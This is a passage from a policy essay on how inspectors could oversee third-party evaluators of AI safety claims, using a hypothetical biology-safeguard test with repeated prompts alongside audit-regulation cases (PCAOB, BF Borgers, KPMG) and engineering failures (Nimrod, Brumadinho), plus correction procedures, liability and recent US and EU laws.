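The evaluator can reasonably reply that sending a request twice reveals more than sending it once, because models don't always give the same answer, but this doesn't justify the sign-off. How much more it reveals depends on how often a request that got through once would get through again, which the evaluator never measured. For the claim to pass at 95% confidence, that rate could be no more than about 1 in 20. The filter also treats identical requests identically, so any request that gets past it once will get past it again,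 and only the model's own refusal can vary.

The evaluator also offers to run 1,400 new requests immediately. The results would be useful to anyone relying on the safeguard, but they cannot change a finding about the evidence the evaluator had on 27 March. The inspector records that the evaluator had not obtained sufficient appropriate evidence when it issued its conclusion. This finding doesn't show that the safeguards fail more often than the developer claims, and nobody has yet seen a harmful answer get past filter 7.

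If only 60 requests had been repeats, the sign-off would still have been supported, because 3,340 different requests would have remained and the evaluator needed 3,328. The inspector would have recorded a breach of good practice, much as the PCAOB does in Part I.B.

### How many files to open

An inspector who opens only some of an evaluator's files may not open the one with the repeated prompts. Suppose an evaluator issued 40 sign-offs in a year and 5 of them lacked sufficient evidence. If the inspector chooses 8 files at random, 32 stay closed, and the chance that all 5 deficient files are among those 32 is:

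32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 × 28/36 ≈ 0.31

The inspector therefore finds at least one deficient file 69% of the time. Inspecting 16 files raises this to 94%.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every deficient file it opens. If it notices the missing evidence only half the time, checking 8 files gives a 42% chance of finding any deficient file. An inspection that finds one will usually miss others, because a random 8 files include, on average, only one of the 5 deficient ones. If all 8 files are sound, the inspector can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 11 of the 40 are deficient.

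Inspectors can improve their chances of finding missing evidence by choosing files that look risky. The PCAOB selects some files based on risk and others at random. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the American audit profession, lists some of the risk factors in its *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021): the company's industry and market value, the audit issues likely to arise, and significant operations in emerging markets. Since 2019 the PCAOB has also sent target teams to examine the same emerging topic at several firms. In 2024 it said it would continue to select some "non-traditional" audit areas, which makes it riskier for a firm to keep good records only where it expects inspectors to look.

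For AI evaluations, a file might deserve attention if a mistake could cost many lives, if the evaluator had only a few days of access, or if the result barely passed. The biology sign-off would qualify because it barely passed, at 0.98 against a limit of 1. But risk factors can mislead. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of the 5 deficient files under three ways of choosing 8. In the middle column, the risk factors work well, and 4 of the 5 deficient files are among the 10 that the inspector considers riskiest. In the right-hand column, they fail completely, and all 5 are among the other 30.

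| How the inspector chooses 8 files | Risk factors work | Risk factors fail |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 40 | 69% | 69% |
| All from the 10 riskiest | 100% | 0% |
| 4 from the 10 riskiest, 4 from the rest | 94% | 54% |

Choosing some records by risk factors and others at random is slightly less effective than using risk factors alone if those factors work, but it avoids the worst result if they don't. The random picks also let the inspector check whether the risk factors work, since AI evaluators have had too few known failures for anyone to be confident of that in advance.

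Files chosen by risk, like hand-picked test requests, can't show how often evidence is missing from the files that weren't chosen. The PCAOB's *Non-Affiliated Firms Inspection Data* page includes the same warning about audits, and also cautions that results may not be comparable over time or among firms.

Inspectors of AI evaluations also have less need to sample than inspectors of audits do, because programs can read much of an evaluation file. An inspector could run automatic checks on all 40 files for repeated prompts, blank answers, missing conversations and implausible timestamps, then choose 8 for people to read in full. These checks would have caught the repeated prompts in seconds, but not a biologist's mistaken judgement that a dangerous answer was harmless.

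### When the records are false

Someone who fabricates records can defeat all of these checks more easily. Two cases from financial auditing show how this happens and what revealed the fabrication.

BF Borgers was a small American audit firm with hundreds of clients. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, charged the firm and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. The SEC (2024) found that staff, on the owner's instructions, had copied working papers from earlier engagements, changed the dates and passed them off as current. The papers regularly described planning meetings that never took place. They also falsely stated that the owner and a separate quality reviewer had approved the work. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans from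 practising before the SEC.

Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now-Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024) reports that a single member of staff applied the electronic approvals of the auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer within seconds of one another. The timestamps therefore cast doubt on files that appeared to document the required plans, meetings and approvals. An inspector who compared each file with the previous year's would also have seen the same text under new dates.

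An AI evaluator could do something similar by relabelling last year's transcripts with the name of a new model. Comparing transcript fingerprints across files would expose exact copies. Changing a word in each transcript would defeat this check, but the evaluator would still need matching conversations on the developer's server.

For years before the SEC banned BF Borgers, PCAOB inspectors found missing evidence in its audits, but the firm kept signing audit opinions. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that inspectors found deficiencies in all 7 audits in the 2017 report, 8 of 9 in 2019, and every audit reviewed in 2021 and 2022. In the 2017 report, the PCAOB wrote that at least seven audit opinions should not have been issued. The firm still grew from 80 public-company clients in 2019 to 168 at the start of the 2021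 inspection, when one partner was responsible for 147 audits. The PCAOB (2022) warned in a report on the firm that the board may take disciplinary action when deficiencies go uncorrected.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, inspected the audits that KPMG's British firm had done of Regenersis and of Carillion, a construction company that later collapsed. An independent tribunal found that KPMG staff had created false or misleading documents and misled the inspectors about when the documents were made, according to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022). The Carillion documents were minutes of year-end meetings and a paper on how the auditors had selected construction contracts for testing. The Regenersis document was a paper on goodwill, an accounting value that arises when one company buys another.

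*The Executive Counsel to the FRC v KPMG*, published by QEB Hollis Whiteman, the chambers of two of the FRC's barristers, sets out the allegation that KPMG's Carillion team created its minutes during the inspection, several months after the audit. A junior auditor had copied minutes into an old document on his manager's instructions. City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor ‘should have questioned’ manager’s instructions, tribunal says* reports that the tribunal found "no other conceivable reason" for this than to make the minutes look contemporaneous.

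The tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million, reduced from £20 million because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and admitted responsibility. It also fined four individuals and excluded them from the profession for seven to ten years. It reprimanded the junior auditor, who it found had acted without integrity but not dishonestly. The case concerned only what KPMG had told the inspectors. There was no allegation of misconduct in the audits themselves or that either company had prepared its accounts improperly.

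*The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG* (Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham, 2023) notes the tribunal's conclusion that the misconduct came to light only because KPMG reported it. The inspectors hadn't discovered the deception. The tribunal also called the emails and other contemporary documents that KPMG supplied "fundamental" to its decisions. The FRC's *Disciplinary Tribunal Report following sanctions against KPMG LLP and others* (2022) adds that KPMG had conducted three separate reviews at an early stage.

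For an AI inspector, this case is the more worrying of the two, because a careful evaluator could write one missing note during an inspection and date it to March without leaving traces as crude as BF Borgers did. The best protection is for the evaluator to give fingerprints of its records to someone else when it closes its file. If the note has no fingerprint from 10 April or earlier, the inspector should treat it as added after closing. It may still be genuine, since people misfile things, but the evaluator would need other evidence of its date. Inspectors also need access to messages outside the file, and staff need a safe way to report an instruction to invent a record. Hamilton & Associates Law Group writes that BF Borgers deleted emails automatically, which would have removed the sort of evidence that mattered most in the KPMG case.

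### Does inspection improve the work?

Academic studies suggest that inspections improve audits, though they cost money and take up auditors' time. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused them. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

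DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on controls. The increase included clients whose accounts contained misstatements and who therefore deserved an adverse opinion. Audit fees also rose, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work. These findings are some evidence that auditors were not issuing more warnings simply because they had become nervous.

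Both studies measure audit quality indirectly, through opinions, accounts and later corrections. AI evaluation has little comparable data, so these studies would be much harder to repeat for AI evaluators, at least until there are far more sign-offs and an agreed way to find out which were wrong.

The simplest measure of whether audits are improving is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), CLS Blue Sky Blog gives 26% for the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% for 2024 and 8% for 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports much higher 2025 rates for two smaller firms, 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, so the PCAOB was still willing to publish high rates for some firms.

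The audit profession attributes the lower rates to firms fixing what earlier inspections had found. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) says the rates indicate "meaningful progress". The Center speaks for the firms, but some evidence supports its view. The rate had already fallen in 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said preliminary results for that year showed a further decrease. Most of the present board took office several months after that, so the present board cannot be responsible for the whole fall.

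CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the PCAOB may have become a weaker inspector. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%, about twice the published figure. The dates of the four reports also span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The blog suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings proposed by inspectors. It calls this speculation, because the law keeps such challenges secret. The SEC can change a report after the board has approved it, and the PCAOB (2026) announced that it had updated an earlier inspection report because of an SEC determination.

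The blog puts the odds at 14,000 to 1 against the Big Four's latest improvement being random variation. An AI model calculated that figure, and the blog's author checked it. The calculation treats the inspected audits as a random sample, but the PCAOB chooses many of them by risk. If inspectors chose easier audits or different areas in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any change in the firms' work or the inspectors' strictness. The calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

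On the public evidence, some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the PCAOB can say how much. The blog sensibly suggests that companies' audit committees should ask their auditors which findings disappeared between the draft report and the final one. An inspector of AI evaluators could answer that question routinely by publishing how many proposed findings it dropped each year and why.

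An inspection body could also measure its own ability to find missing evidence. As a positive control, it could give its inspectors some files from which a colleague had removed evidence or in which 1,400 prompts were repeats. A falling deficiency rate would be good evidence that evaluators were improving if inspectors found the problem in nine of ten such files every year. But if they found it in nine one year and five the next, the rate could fall by nearly half while the evaluators' work stayed the same.

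The PCAOB's plans could make its own rates even harder to interpret. Its new board wants to inspect a firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports that a draft plan to do this was open for comment until 4 September. The change has some merit, because a firm that gives one partner 147 audits has a fault that inspectors could spot from its staffing before reading a single working paper. But the biology evaluator's quality control would probably have passed such an inspection, because it had a written plan, a named reviewer for every item and a file closed on time. The inspector found the repeated prompts by opening the file and drawing the sample again.

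## What follows when a sign-off lacked evidence

An inspector found the gap in the biology evaluator's evidence while the safeguard still seemed to be working. Gaps in the evidence for two engineering sign-offs, on a British military aircraft and a Brazilian dam, became public only after people had died.

### QinetiQ and the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and that a hot-air duct ignited it.

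BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence wrote a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. BAE did the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". For many of the open hazards, it recommended only further work. The fire hazard at the duct carried both labels, so the percentages overlap. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable".

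QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. According to Haddon-Cave, it also never clarified its role, sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions there. He called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". BAE had given the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. But an independent adviser's job is to check what the company tells it, and QinetiQ would have had a good chance of noticing the open hazards if it had read the reports.

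Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this treat the safety case as paperwork. An AI evaluator could make the same assumption about a model that the public has used for months without a known disaster.

According to the review, a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the physical cause can only be established as probable. This doubt doesn't help QinetiQ, because its sign-off was unsupported when given, regardless of what started the fire.

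### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, the tailings dam holding back wet mine waste at Vale's Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine, near Brumadinho in Brazil, failed suddenly (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019, *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*). About three quarters of the waste escaped in less than five minutes and 270 people died, according to BTW Media. The German testing company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable the year before.

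TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 for undrained conditions, in which water cannot leave the waste fast enough to relieve the pressure. The factor of safety is the dam's strength divided by the load on it, so at 1 the dam is on the point of failing. With a calculated factor of 1.09, the dam would be at that point if its true strength were about 8% lower than the engineers assumed.

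World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) notes that the calculation also depended on unreliable readings of water pressure inside the dam. None of the inclinometers, which detect ground movement, had been installed correctly. The engineers had no seismological analysis or foundation study, so they had no information about what might trigger liquefaction, in which saturated waste suddenly flows like a liquid. They did know that liquefaction would bring down the entire dam at once. Brazil's federal police concluded in 2021 that exploratory drilling had triggered the liquefaction.

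TÜV SÜD's report disclosed some of this. It included pictures of cracks in the drainage channels and recommended a monitoring system that could detect tiny movements, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2019). TÜV SÜD still certified the dam as sound and said it met the minimum legal requirements for stability. It later wrote that the declaration it sent to Vale described the dam's condition at that time and came with a very comprehensive report. Dams do change after an inspection, and Vale could read the report's warnings. But the 1.09 figure and the faulty instruments already existed when TÜV SÜD signed, and anyone who saw only the declaration wouldn't have learned about either.

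QinetiQ signed off without reading BAE's reports, and an inspector could have caught this by asking for its notes on them. TÜV SÜD did a long analysis but stated its conclusion with more certainty than the analysis supported. Its file would have looked full, so an inspector would have had to judge whether a factor of 1.09, calculated from unreliable readings, justified the word "stable". An AI evaluator would repeat QinetiQ's fault if it signed off on a safety case after only a slide presentation. It would repeat TÜV SÜD's if it reported a bound of 0.98 failures per 1,000 against a limit of 1, using a grader whose error rate nobody had measured.

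In both cases there was time to put things right. At least eight months passed between the completion of the Nimrod safety case and the crash, and about five between TÜV SÜD's report and the collapse of the dam.

### Correcting or withdrawing a conclusion

American auditors have had a rule for sign-offs that lacked evidence since 1983. The version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901* in force until 15 December 2026 applies when an auditor discovers after signing that it left out a necessary procedure, though nothing suggests that the accounts are wrong. The auditor considers whether its other work, or a later audit, makes up for the omission. If not, and people still rely on the report, the auditor must promptly do the missing work or find an alternative. If it can do neither, the standard's only instruction is to consult a lawyer.

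The new *AS 2901*, which takes effect on that date, is stricter. An auditor that lacked sufficient appropriate evidence must either obtain it or act to stop people relying on the report. The auditor is exempt only if probably nobody relies on the report, and it must normally assume that people do if the company's most recent filing includes the report. The PCAOB's *Responding to Engagement Deficiencies After the Issuance of a Review Report* also requires auditors to address deficiencies in their reviews of brokers and dealers, even though a review gives less assurance than an audit. By analogy, an AI evaluator that gave only limited assurance should correct its mistakes too.

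A separate standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2905*, covers facts that existed when the auditor signed and would have changed its report. The auditor does not have to keep looking for such facts, but it must investigate as soon as practicable if credible information about them turns up. A change after signing, such as a retrained filter, only makes the conclusion lapse.

An evaluator of safety cases could combine the two standards into the following procedure.

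1. Tell the developer about the gap on the day it comes to light, and find out who still relies on the sign-off. Assume that someone does while a current safety case, a contract or a regulator's file cites it.
2. Look for other evidence that fills the gap. If the evaluator already had it when it signed, the conclusion was supported after all and only the file needs correcting.
3. Otherwise do the missing work, on the same model and safeguards as before.
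4. If the new evidence supports the conclusion, publish a correction that gives the date of that evidence.
5. If the evidence is unobtainable or points the other way, withdraw the conclusion. Ask the developer to tell everyone who relies on it, and check that the developer has done so.
6. If the developer refuses, tell each member of its board, then any regulator with authority over it and every user the evaluator knows of.

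When an investigation is likely to take a long time and the report will probably need revising, the PCAOB wants the company to warn people immediately not to rely on it. Any notice from the auditor should be precise and factual, disclose no more than necessary, and avoid comment on anyone's conduct or motives. If the company obstructs the investigation, the auditor may say only that it has received information the company has not helped to check, and that the report can no longer be relied on if the information is true. The auditor may say this only if it believes the accounts are likely to be misleading.

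These steps are harder for AI evaluators to follow. An auditor that cannot reach thousands of shareholders can ask the SEC or a stock exchange to inform them. An AI evaluator may have no such body, and its confidentiality agreement may prevent it from explaining what went wrong. If its reports need the developer's approval, it might not be able to retract one. The agreement should therefore let the evaluator announce publicly, without anyone's consent, that it has withdrawn a conclusion, even if the developer may redact the reasons.

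AI evaluators have begun to correct the record. SecureBio has committed to publishing corrections, and METR has asked people not to describe its early pilots as audits of GPT-4 and Claude. In making that request, METR corrected a description of its work but did not withdraw a conclusion.

The evaluator should also look for the same mistake elsewhere. The PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments on this in September, subject to the SEC's approval. Under them, an audit firm must check its other engagements for a similar deficiency only if the first deficiency left, or could leave, a conclusion without enough evidence, or could make the overall conclusion inappropriate. The repeated prompts in the biology file easily meet this test. The team member who forgot to change the random seed may have used the same program on other engagements, so the evaluator should search every file that contains its output.

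### Retesting the biology safeguard

The inspector's comment form reaches the evaluator on 1 July. People are still relying on the sign-off, because it does not expire until 20 September, the developer still uses model 2.1 with filter 7, and its safety case cites the evaluator's conclusion. The evaluator has tested 2,000 different requests without a failure and has no other evidence about the failure rate. It needs to test 1,400 more, which will take eight days at its March pace.

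Before starting, it writes down that it will draw 1,400 requests from the same sampling plan with a new seed, confirm by program that none repeats an earlier request, and allow no failures. This completes the test it planned in February and does not give the safeguard a second chance. A safeguard that fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have less than a 5% chance of getting through all 3,400 different requests without a detected failure.

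The evaluator can combine the two batches only because the system has not changed. On their own, 1,400 clean trials with this grader would give an upper bound of about 2.4 failures per 1,000. If the developer had moved to filter 8 in June, the March conclusion would already have lapsed, and a new one would require 3,328 clean trials of filter 8.

The table gives four possible results. The bounds are at 95% confidence and allow for a grader that catches 90% of failures.

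| Result of the retest | Upper bound per 1,000 | What happens to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 1,400 new trials | 0.98 | The evaluator confirms it, with a new date |
| One failure | 1.55 | The evaluator withdraws it and expresses no conclusion |
| Seven failures | 4.3 | The evaluator replaces it with an adverse conclusion |
| The developer refuses access | 1.66 | The evaluator withdraws it and reports the refusal |

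If there are no failures, the evaluator could publish this:

> We did not have enough evidence for our conclusion of 27 March that the safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful biology requests. We had counted 1,400 repeated requests as new ones. Between 6 and 13 July we sent 1,400 different requests to model 2.1 with filter 7 and found no failures. With this evidence we have reasonable assurance, as of 14 July, that the claim is true. Our conclusion still lapses on 20 September, or earlier under the conditions in our original report.

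The claim is supported again, but the inspector's finding stands because an insurer that covered the developer in April relied on a statement the evaluator did not yet have grounds to make. The evaluator adds the new transcripts to its file as a dated late addition and leaves the faulty list of requests in place.

A single failure is the most awkward result. With an allowance for the grader's misses, it suggests a rate of about 0.33 per 1,000, only a third of the limit, and the claim may well be true. A safeguard that failed once in 2,000 requests would have a 47% chance of producing at least one detected failure in the 1,400 new trials. But the upper bound is now about 1.55, and the evaluator promised 95% confidence that the rate was below 1. It has to change its conclusion:

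> Our conclusion of 27 March about the biology safeguards is no longer reliable. We had counted 1,400 repeated requests as new ones. When we replaced them, one request drew a harmful answer. The failure rate could be as high as about 1.55 in 1,000, above the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. This result does not show that the claim is false, but we now express no conclusion on it.

The notice doesn't describe the request that got through. Those details go only to the developer. If the evaluator wants to try again, it has to plan a new, larger test and start its count from zero. Until that test is finished, the developer's wider conclusion about releasing the model lacks one of the four claims it depends on.

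### What the developer should do meanwhile

The public is still using the model during the eight days of retesting. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it within hours, whereas Vale could not have emptied its dam that quickly. The developer's broad options are to restrict the model, add safeguards, or carry on and justify doing so.

The developer might restrict the model to answering detailed biology questions only for laboratories whose identity it has checked. Legitimate researchers without a verified account would lose a useful tool for a week or so. If the model's weights are already public, the developer can only warn people and withdraw its own claim.

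Extra safeguards disrupt users less, but they can interfere with the retest. If the developer makes filter 7 stricter, it has changed the tested system, and the March conclusion lapses under its own terms. To avoid this, the developer can leave filter 7 unchanged and place a second filter in front of it. The evaluator can then test filter 7 without the second filter. Since a second filter can only block more requests, the measured failure rate should overstate the rate that users encounter. The developer can also suspend accounts after fewer blocked requests and have staff read more of the suspicious conversations.

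A developer could argue for carrying on unchanged because the missing evidence makes little difference to the number of harmful requests that might get through. Suppose the model receives 200 harmful biology requests a day, or 1,600 during the retest. On average, up to 1.6 of them would get through at the bound the evaluator originally reported and up to 2.7 at the corrected bound, so the worst plausible number rises by about one. This argument has some force, but it depends on treating the requests as random draws from the sampling plan, and an attacker who has found a weakness will use it repeatedly. Even one more harmful answer is also serious if it might contribute to a great many deaths.

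The Nimrod fleet is a precedent for continuing to operate. After the crash, a coroner recommended that the RAF ground the aircraft until it had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave disagreed because he thought the coroner had misunderstood the legal test, which requires operators to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The fleet kept flying, and the RAF and the ministry took many steps to deal with the faults that the accident and later investigations had revealed. They kept Haddon-Cave closely informed, and he would have issued an immediate interim report if he had become concerned about the crews' safety, but he never found it necessary.

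A developer that keeps its model running after the evaluator's sign-off is found to have lacked evidence should record who made that decision, how long it applies, and what would end it. It should also show its reasons to an outsider who is free to object. Those reasons can't include the sign-off in question, and a period of use without a known incident isn't enough.

For the biology model, restriction is the better choice because the possible harm is very large, the developer can reverse the restriction at any time, and the test will take only eight days. If a failure occurs during the test, the restriction should stay until a repaired filter has passed its own 3,328 trials, which would take about 19 days at the same pace.

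### Consequences for the evaluator

The biology evaluator made an honest mistake, so the natural response is to correct how it works. Its program should reject repeated requests, and its reviewers need training to check more than a list's length and range of topics. An outside expert might also read its next few sign-offs before release.

After Haddon-Cave's review, QinetiQ appointed Sir Robert Nelson, a former High Court judge, to oversee its internal investigation, assess how it organised its advisory work in Britain and propose what it should do. He reported to QinetiQ's own board, so his oversight was weaker than an inspector's would have been. Haddon-Cave had also singled out two people at QinetiQ, its task manager and its technical assurance manager, which made it harder to treat responsibility as belonging only to the company as a whole.

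Haddon-Cave also criticised the client, writing that the ministry's team had "outsourced its thinking". He recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house, make them more focused and call them "Risk Cases". In a statement seven weeks after his report, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent Military Airworthiness Authority (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). An AI developer likewise still has to read its own safety case after hiring someone to check it.

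When an evaluator skips work to save money, retraining won't help, but a fine might. Brundage and colleagues would let an "auditor of auditors" fine evaluators for serious violations or refer them for enforcement. The fine has to reflect the odds of discovery. An inspector who opens 8 of an evaluator's 40 files, and notices missing evidence half the time, has a one in ten chance of catching any particular deficient file. If the evaluator saved $100,000 by leaving out tests, the fine must exceed $1 million to outweigh the savings on average. Scholl mentions in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid just $745,000.

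Loss of licence is the obvious penalty for fabricated records, and the SEC permanently banned BF Borgers for them. This penalty is hard to use for lesser faults. Scholl notes that clients deserted Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, but that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Even fewer organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, so an inspector would hesitate to close one, and the evaluator would know that. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors with separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. An inspector could then suspend only the biosecurity endorsement and let the organisation continue its other work.

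### Liability and safe harbours

People who suffer harm might also sue an evaluator whose sign-off reassured them. The threat of a lawsuit could make an evaluator more careful when its client would prefer leniency. Weak penalties can fail to deter leniency, as Scholl's account of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis illustrates. He uses the example to criticise a competitive market in AI verification, not to argue for lawsuits. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an agency would not give the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused would have lost market share at once, whereas penalties came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

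Scholl criticizes a proposal by the non-profit Fathom under which AI developers would choose among government-licensed verifiers and receive partial protection from liability in return for certification. He expects the verifiers to compete on speed and cost while doing the minimum the government requires. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but he objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. Random assignment still seems worthwhile if the verifiers would otherwise compete on leniency.

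Brundage and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that evaluators may reasonably turn down the riskiest systems, which most need independent assessment. Evaluators usually have far less money than developers or insurers, and their potential liability may be out of proportion to their fees and their part in any harm. A developer might also sue an evaluator over good-faith criticism if its products or share price suffered afterwards.

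Liability works especially badly for catastrophes. An evaluator with $5 million in assets can't pay more than $5 million, so the prospect of a billion-dollar judgment gives it no more reason to be careful than a $5 million one would. The risk of either is reason enough to refuse the job. An evaluator that accepts might protect itself with wording that commits it to nothing, as some auditors of online platforms did when they declined to give assurance on recommendation algorithms.

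A safe harbour is a legal protection for people who meet set conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrow one for auditors and researchers who test in good faith under disclosed rules, handle sensitive information properly and follow established best practice. It would protect them from lawsuits and from developers suspending their accounts. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met the conditions. Developers can publish permission to test and promise not to retaliate without waiting for legislation. Brundage and colleagues also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for a harm that the audit covered.

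The distinction between a false claim and an unsupported sign-off suggests how to limit evaluators' liability. An evaluator that had sufficient evidence but turned out to be wrong should be protected, because liability would punish it for bad luck and drive it out of the work. An evaluator that signed off without reading the reports, as QinetiQ did, should have no protection. For carelessness between these extremes, capping liability at some multiple of the fee would still give evaluators a reason to be careful without making the work uninsurable. The developer should remain fully liable whatever the evaluator signed, so that the cap doesn't leave victims without compensation. To discourage empty wording, the protection could require the evaluator to either give a definite conclusion or name the evidence it lacked.

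The biology evaluator is a hard case under such a rule. It planned and reviewed its work but missed a fault that a simple program would have caught. It also corrected the mistake within two weeks of hearing about it, and the law should encourage prompt correction. The FRC reduced KPMG's fine partly because the firm had reported itself. Fear of a lawsuit discourages corrections, since anyone who wants to sue can use a published correction as evidence. The older *AS 2901* does not apply once someone has threatened or begun legal proceedings over the auditor's work. The new version has no such exception, and a safe harbour for AI evaluators could go further by barring courts from treating a prompt correction as an admission of negligence.

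## Who has the power to inspect AI evaluators

Evaluators of frontier models don't yet have to answer to an inspector who can open any file, as the one in the biology example can. American states passed their first laws on AI auditing in 2026, and the EU's rules are older, but both put most of the duties on developers. The rules that do apply to auditors mainly determine who may work as one.

### The laws already passed

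The table compares one Illinois law, two California laws, and the EU's AI Act together with the Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must have an audit** | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody | Signatories of the Code, for models with systemic risk, with two exceptions |
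| **Who may do it** | A third party with no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee | Any auditor; the state designates those that apply and qualify | From 2029, only registered auditors | "Adequately qualified" independent evaluators |
| **Level of assurance** | No grade; the auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" | None | No grade; the auditor signs that the audit followed the law | None |
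| **Records** | The developer keeps the audit report for the life of the model plus five years | Designated auditors keep whatever they redact from filings for five years | The auditor gives the client a signed and dated report | The developer keeps records of evaluations for ten years |
| **Who can see the evaluator's file** | The state gets the report, with no evident right to the file | The state gets application papers and annual reports | The state may investigate alleged violations | The AI Office can demand the developer's documents |
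| **Penalties** | Developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Auditor: loss of designation | Auditor: removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | Developer: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the developer must give the auditor reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, under security protocols. Auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to material that evaluators elsewhere have to negotiate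 for.

According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General both receive the audit report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version. The Attorney General can fine a developer that breaks the law. But if an auditor found substantial compliance after seeing only a slide presentation, the report might not reveal how little work the auditor had done. The Attorney General might obtain the auditor's papers while investigating the developer, but would first need a reason to investigate.

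California's governor signed both of its laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary, and the text doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. A designated IVO reports every year on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance. It doesn't have to list its evaluations or submit the evidence behind them. The five-year rule covers only what an IVO removes from the documents it files with the state, so it wouldn't have preserved the biology evaluator's transcripts.

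AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors but not for developers. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This power to investigate is the closest any of the three state laws comes to inspection, but it depends on an allegation. The repeated prompts in the biology file would not have led to a complaint, because nobody knew about them.

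Lawmakers also weakened AB 1405. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from working for a client within 12 months before or after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, and otherwise relies on a general ban on interests that would impair independence. Under a separate rule for licensed accountants, the California Board of Accountancy must investigate and report back if the agency finds that one has broken the law.

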